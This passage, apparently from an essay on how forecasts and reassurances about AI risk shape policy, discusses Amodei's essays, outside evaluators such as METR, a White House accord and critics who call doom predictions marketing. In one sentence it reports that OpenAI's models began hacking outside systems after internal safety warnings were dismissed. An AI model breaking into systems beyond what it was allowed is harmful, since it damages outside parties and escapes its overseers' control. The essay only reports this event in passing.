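The theory can support advice about who should speak and how. A bank examiner who finds a bank short of cash has to decide when to announce it and what to say about deposits, but neither decision changes how much cash the bank has. Forecasters of AI risk have similar choices. They can state what they expect if companies carry on as now and what they expect under a particular rule, as ozone scientists did with different limits on CFCs. These forecasts can stay accurate while people react, because the reaction is part of the condition. Forecasters can also avoid adding that the winner of an AI race will rule the world, since that claim gives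 governments a reason to hurry. Nobody has tested whether such wording changes what officials do.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adopts some of this style. He rejects the idea that building AI means rolling "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, and says the right choices can make the risks very small. A conditional forecast like this is more useful to a legislator than a probability alone. But it is also reassuring, and his company sells AI, so it deserves the same skepticism as his warnings.

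Claims about a company's models need less discounting when they come from outside evaluators. Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, highlights Amodei's admission that although Anthropic's risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In November METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help. This claim is more informative coming from METR than from Anthropic, which could have made it to impress investors.

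### Promises and reassurances have effects too

People act on promises about AI as well as on warnings of catastrophe. Amodei began his September essay by predicting that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If that is right, every month of delay means more deaths, and he gives the benefits of AI as one of his reasons for not stopping its development. A promise of abundance can therefore speed up AI development at least as directly as a warning can, and the person making the promise usually wants it to.

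Official optimism has become a policy as well. On the day of the White House accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", which builds a forecast into the government's name for the technology. Basu summarizes the accord's terms as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and self-policing. Reassurance can make a system less safe, because people who believe it is safe have less reason to check it. That same day, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. It is unknown whether public optimism played a role, but sociologists who study the effects of fear should also study those of confidence.

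Publicly calling predictions of doom a sales pitch also has consequences. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, describes existential risk as Anthropic's marketing department. Readers who accept this have a reason to ignore the company's next warning, even if the danger is real. But the charge can also give a company a reason to make a sacrifice to show that it means what it says, as Sacks's dare did for Anthropic. Some people who make the charge invest in AI, and others want attention for a different problem. As with executives, these interests are a reason to discount what they say, but don't make them wrong.

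The critics' best reply is that the expectations may be alike in form, but the people who voice them have very unequal power. An academic who predicts superintelligence can write another paper, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, can spend money on building what he predicts. By Mowshowitz's count, it had about $131 billion on hand in October. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race Amodei wanted to slow. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but he thinks that nothing about AI's future is inevitable and that people should take Amodei's writing just seriously enough to stop trusting him with so much power.

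This reply is strong because it doesn't depend on the warnings being false or insincere. If Amodei is right about the danger, it is alarming that a few executives decide how fast to approach it, and if he is wrong, they are still spending vast sums based on his forecast. The events of that autumn also suggest that one rich company can fulfill a prediction of more capable AI by building it, but cannot make the whole industry show restraint. That would require governments to regulate AI somewhat as they regulate aircraft, as Amodei himself now argues.
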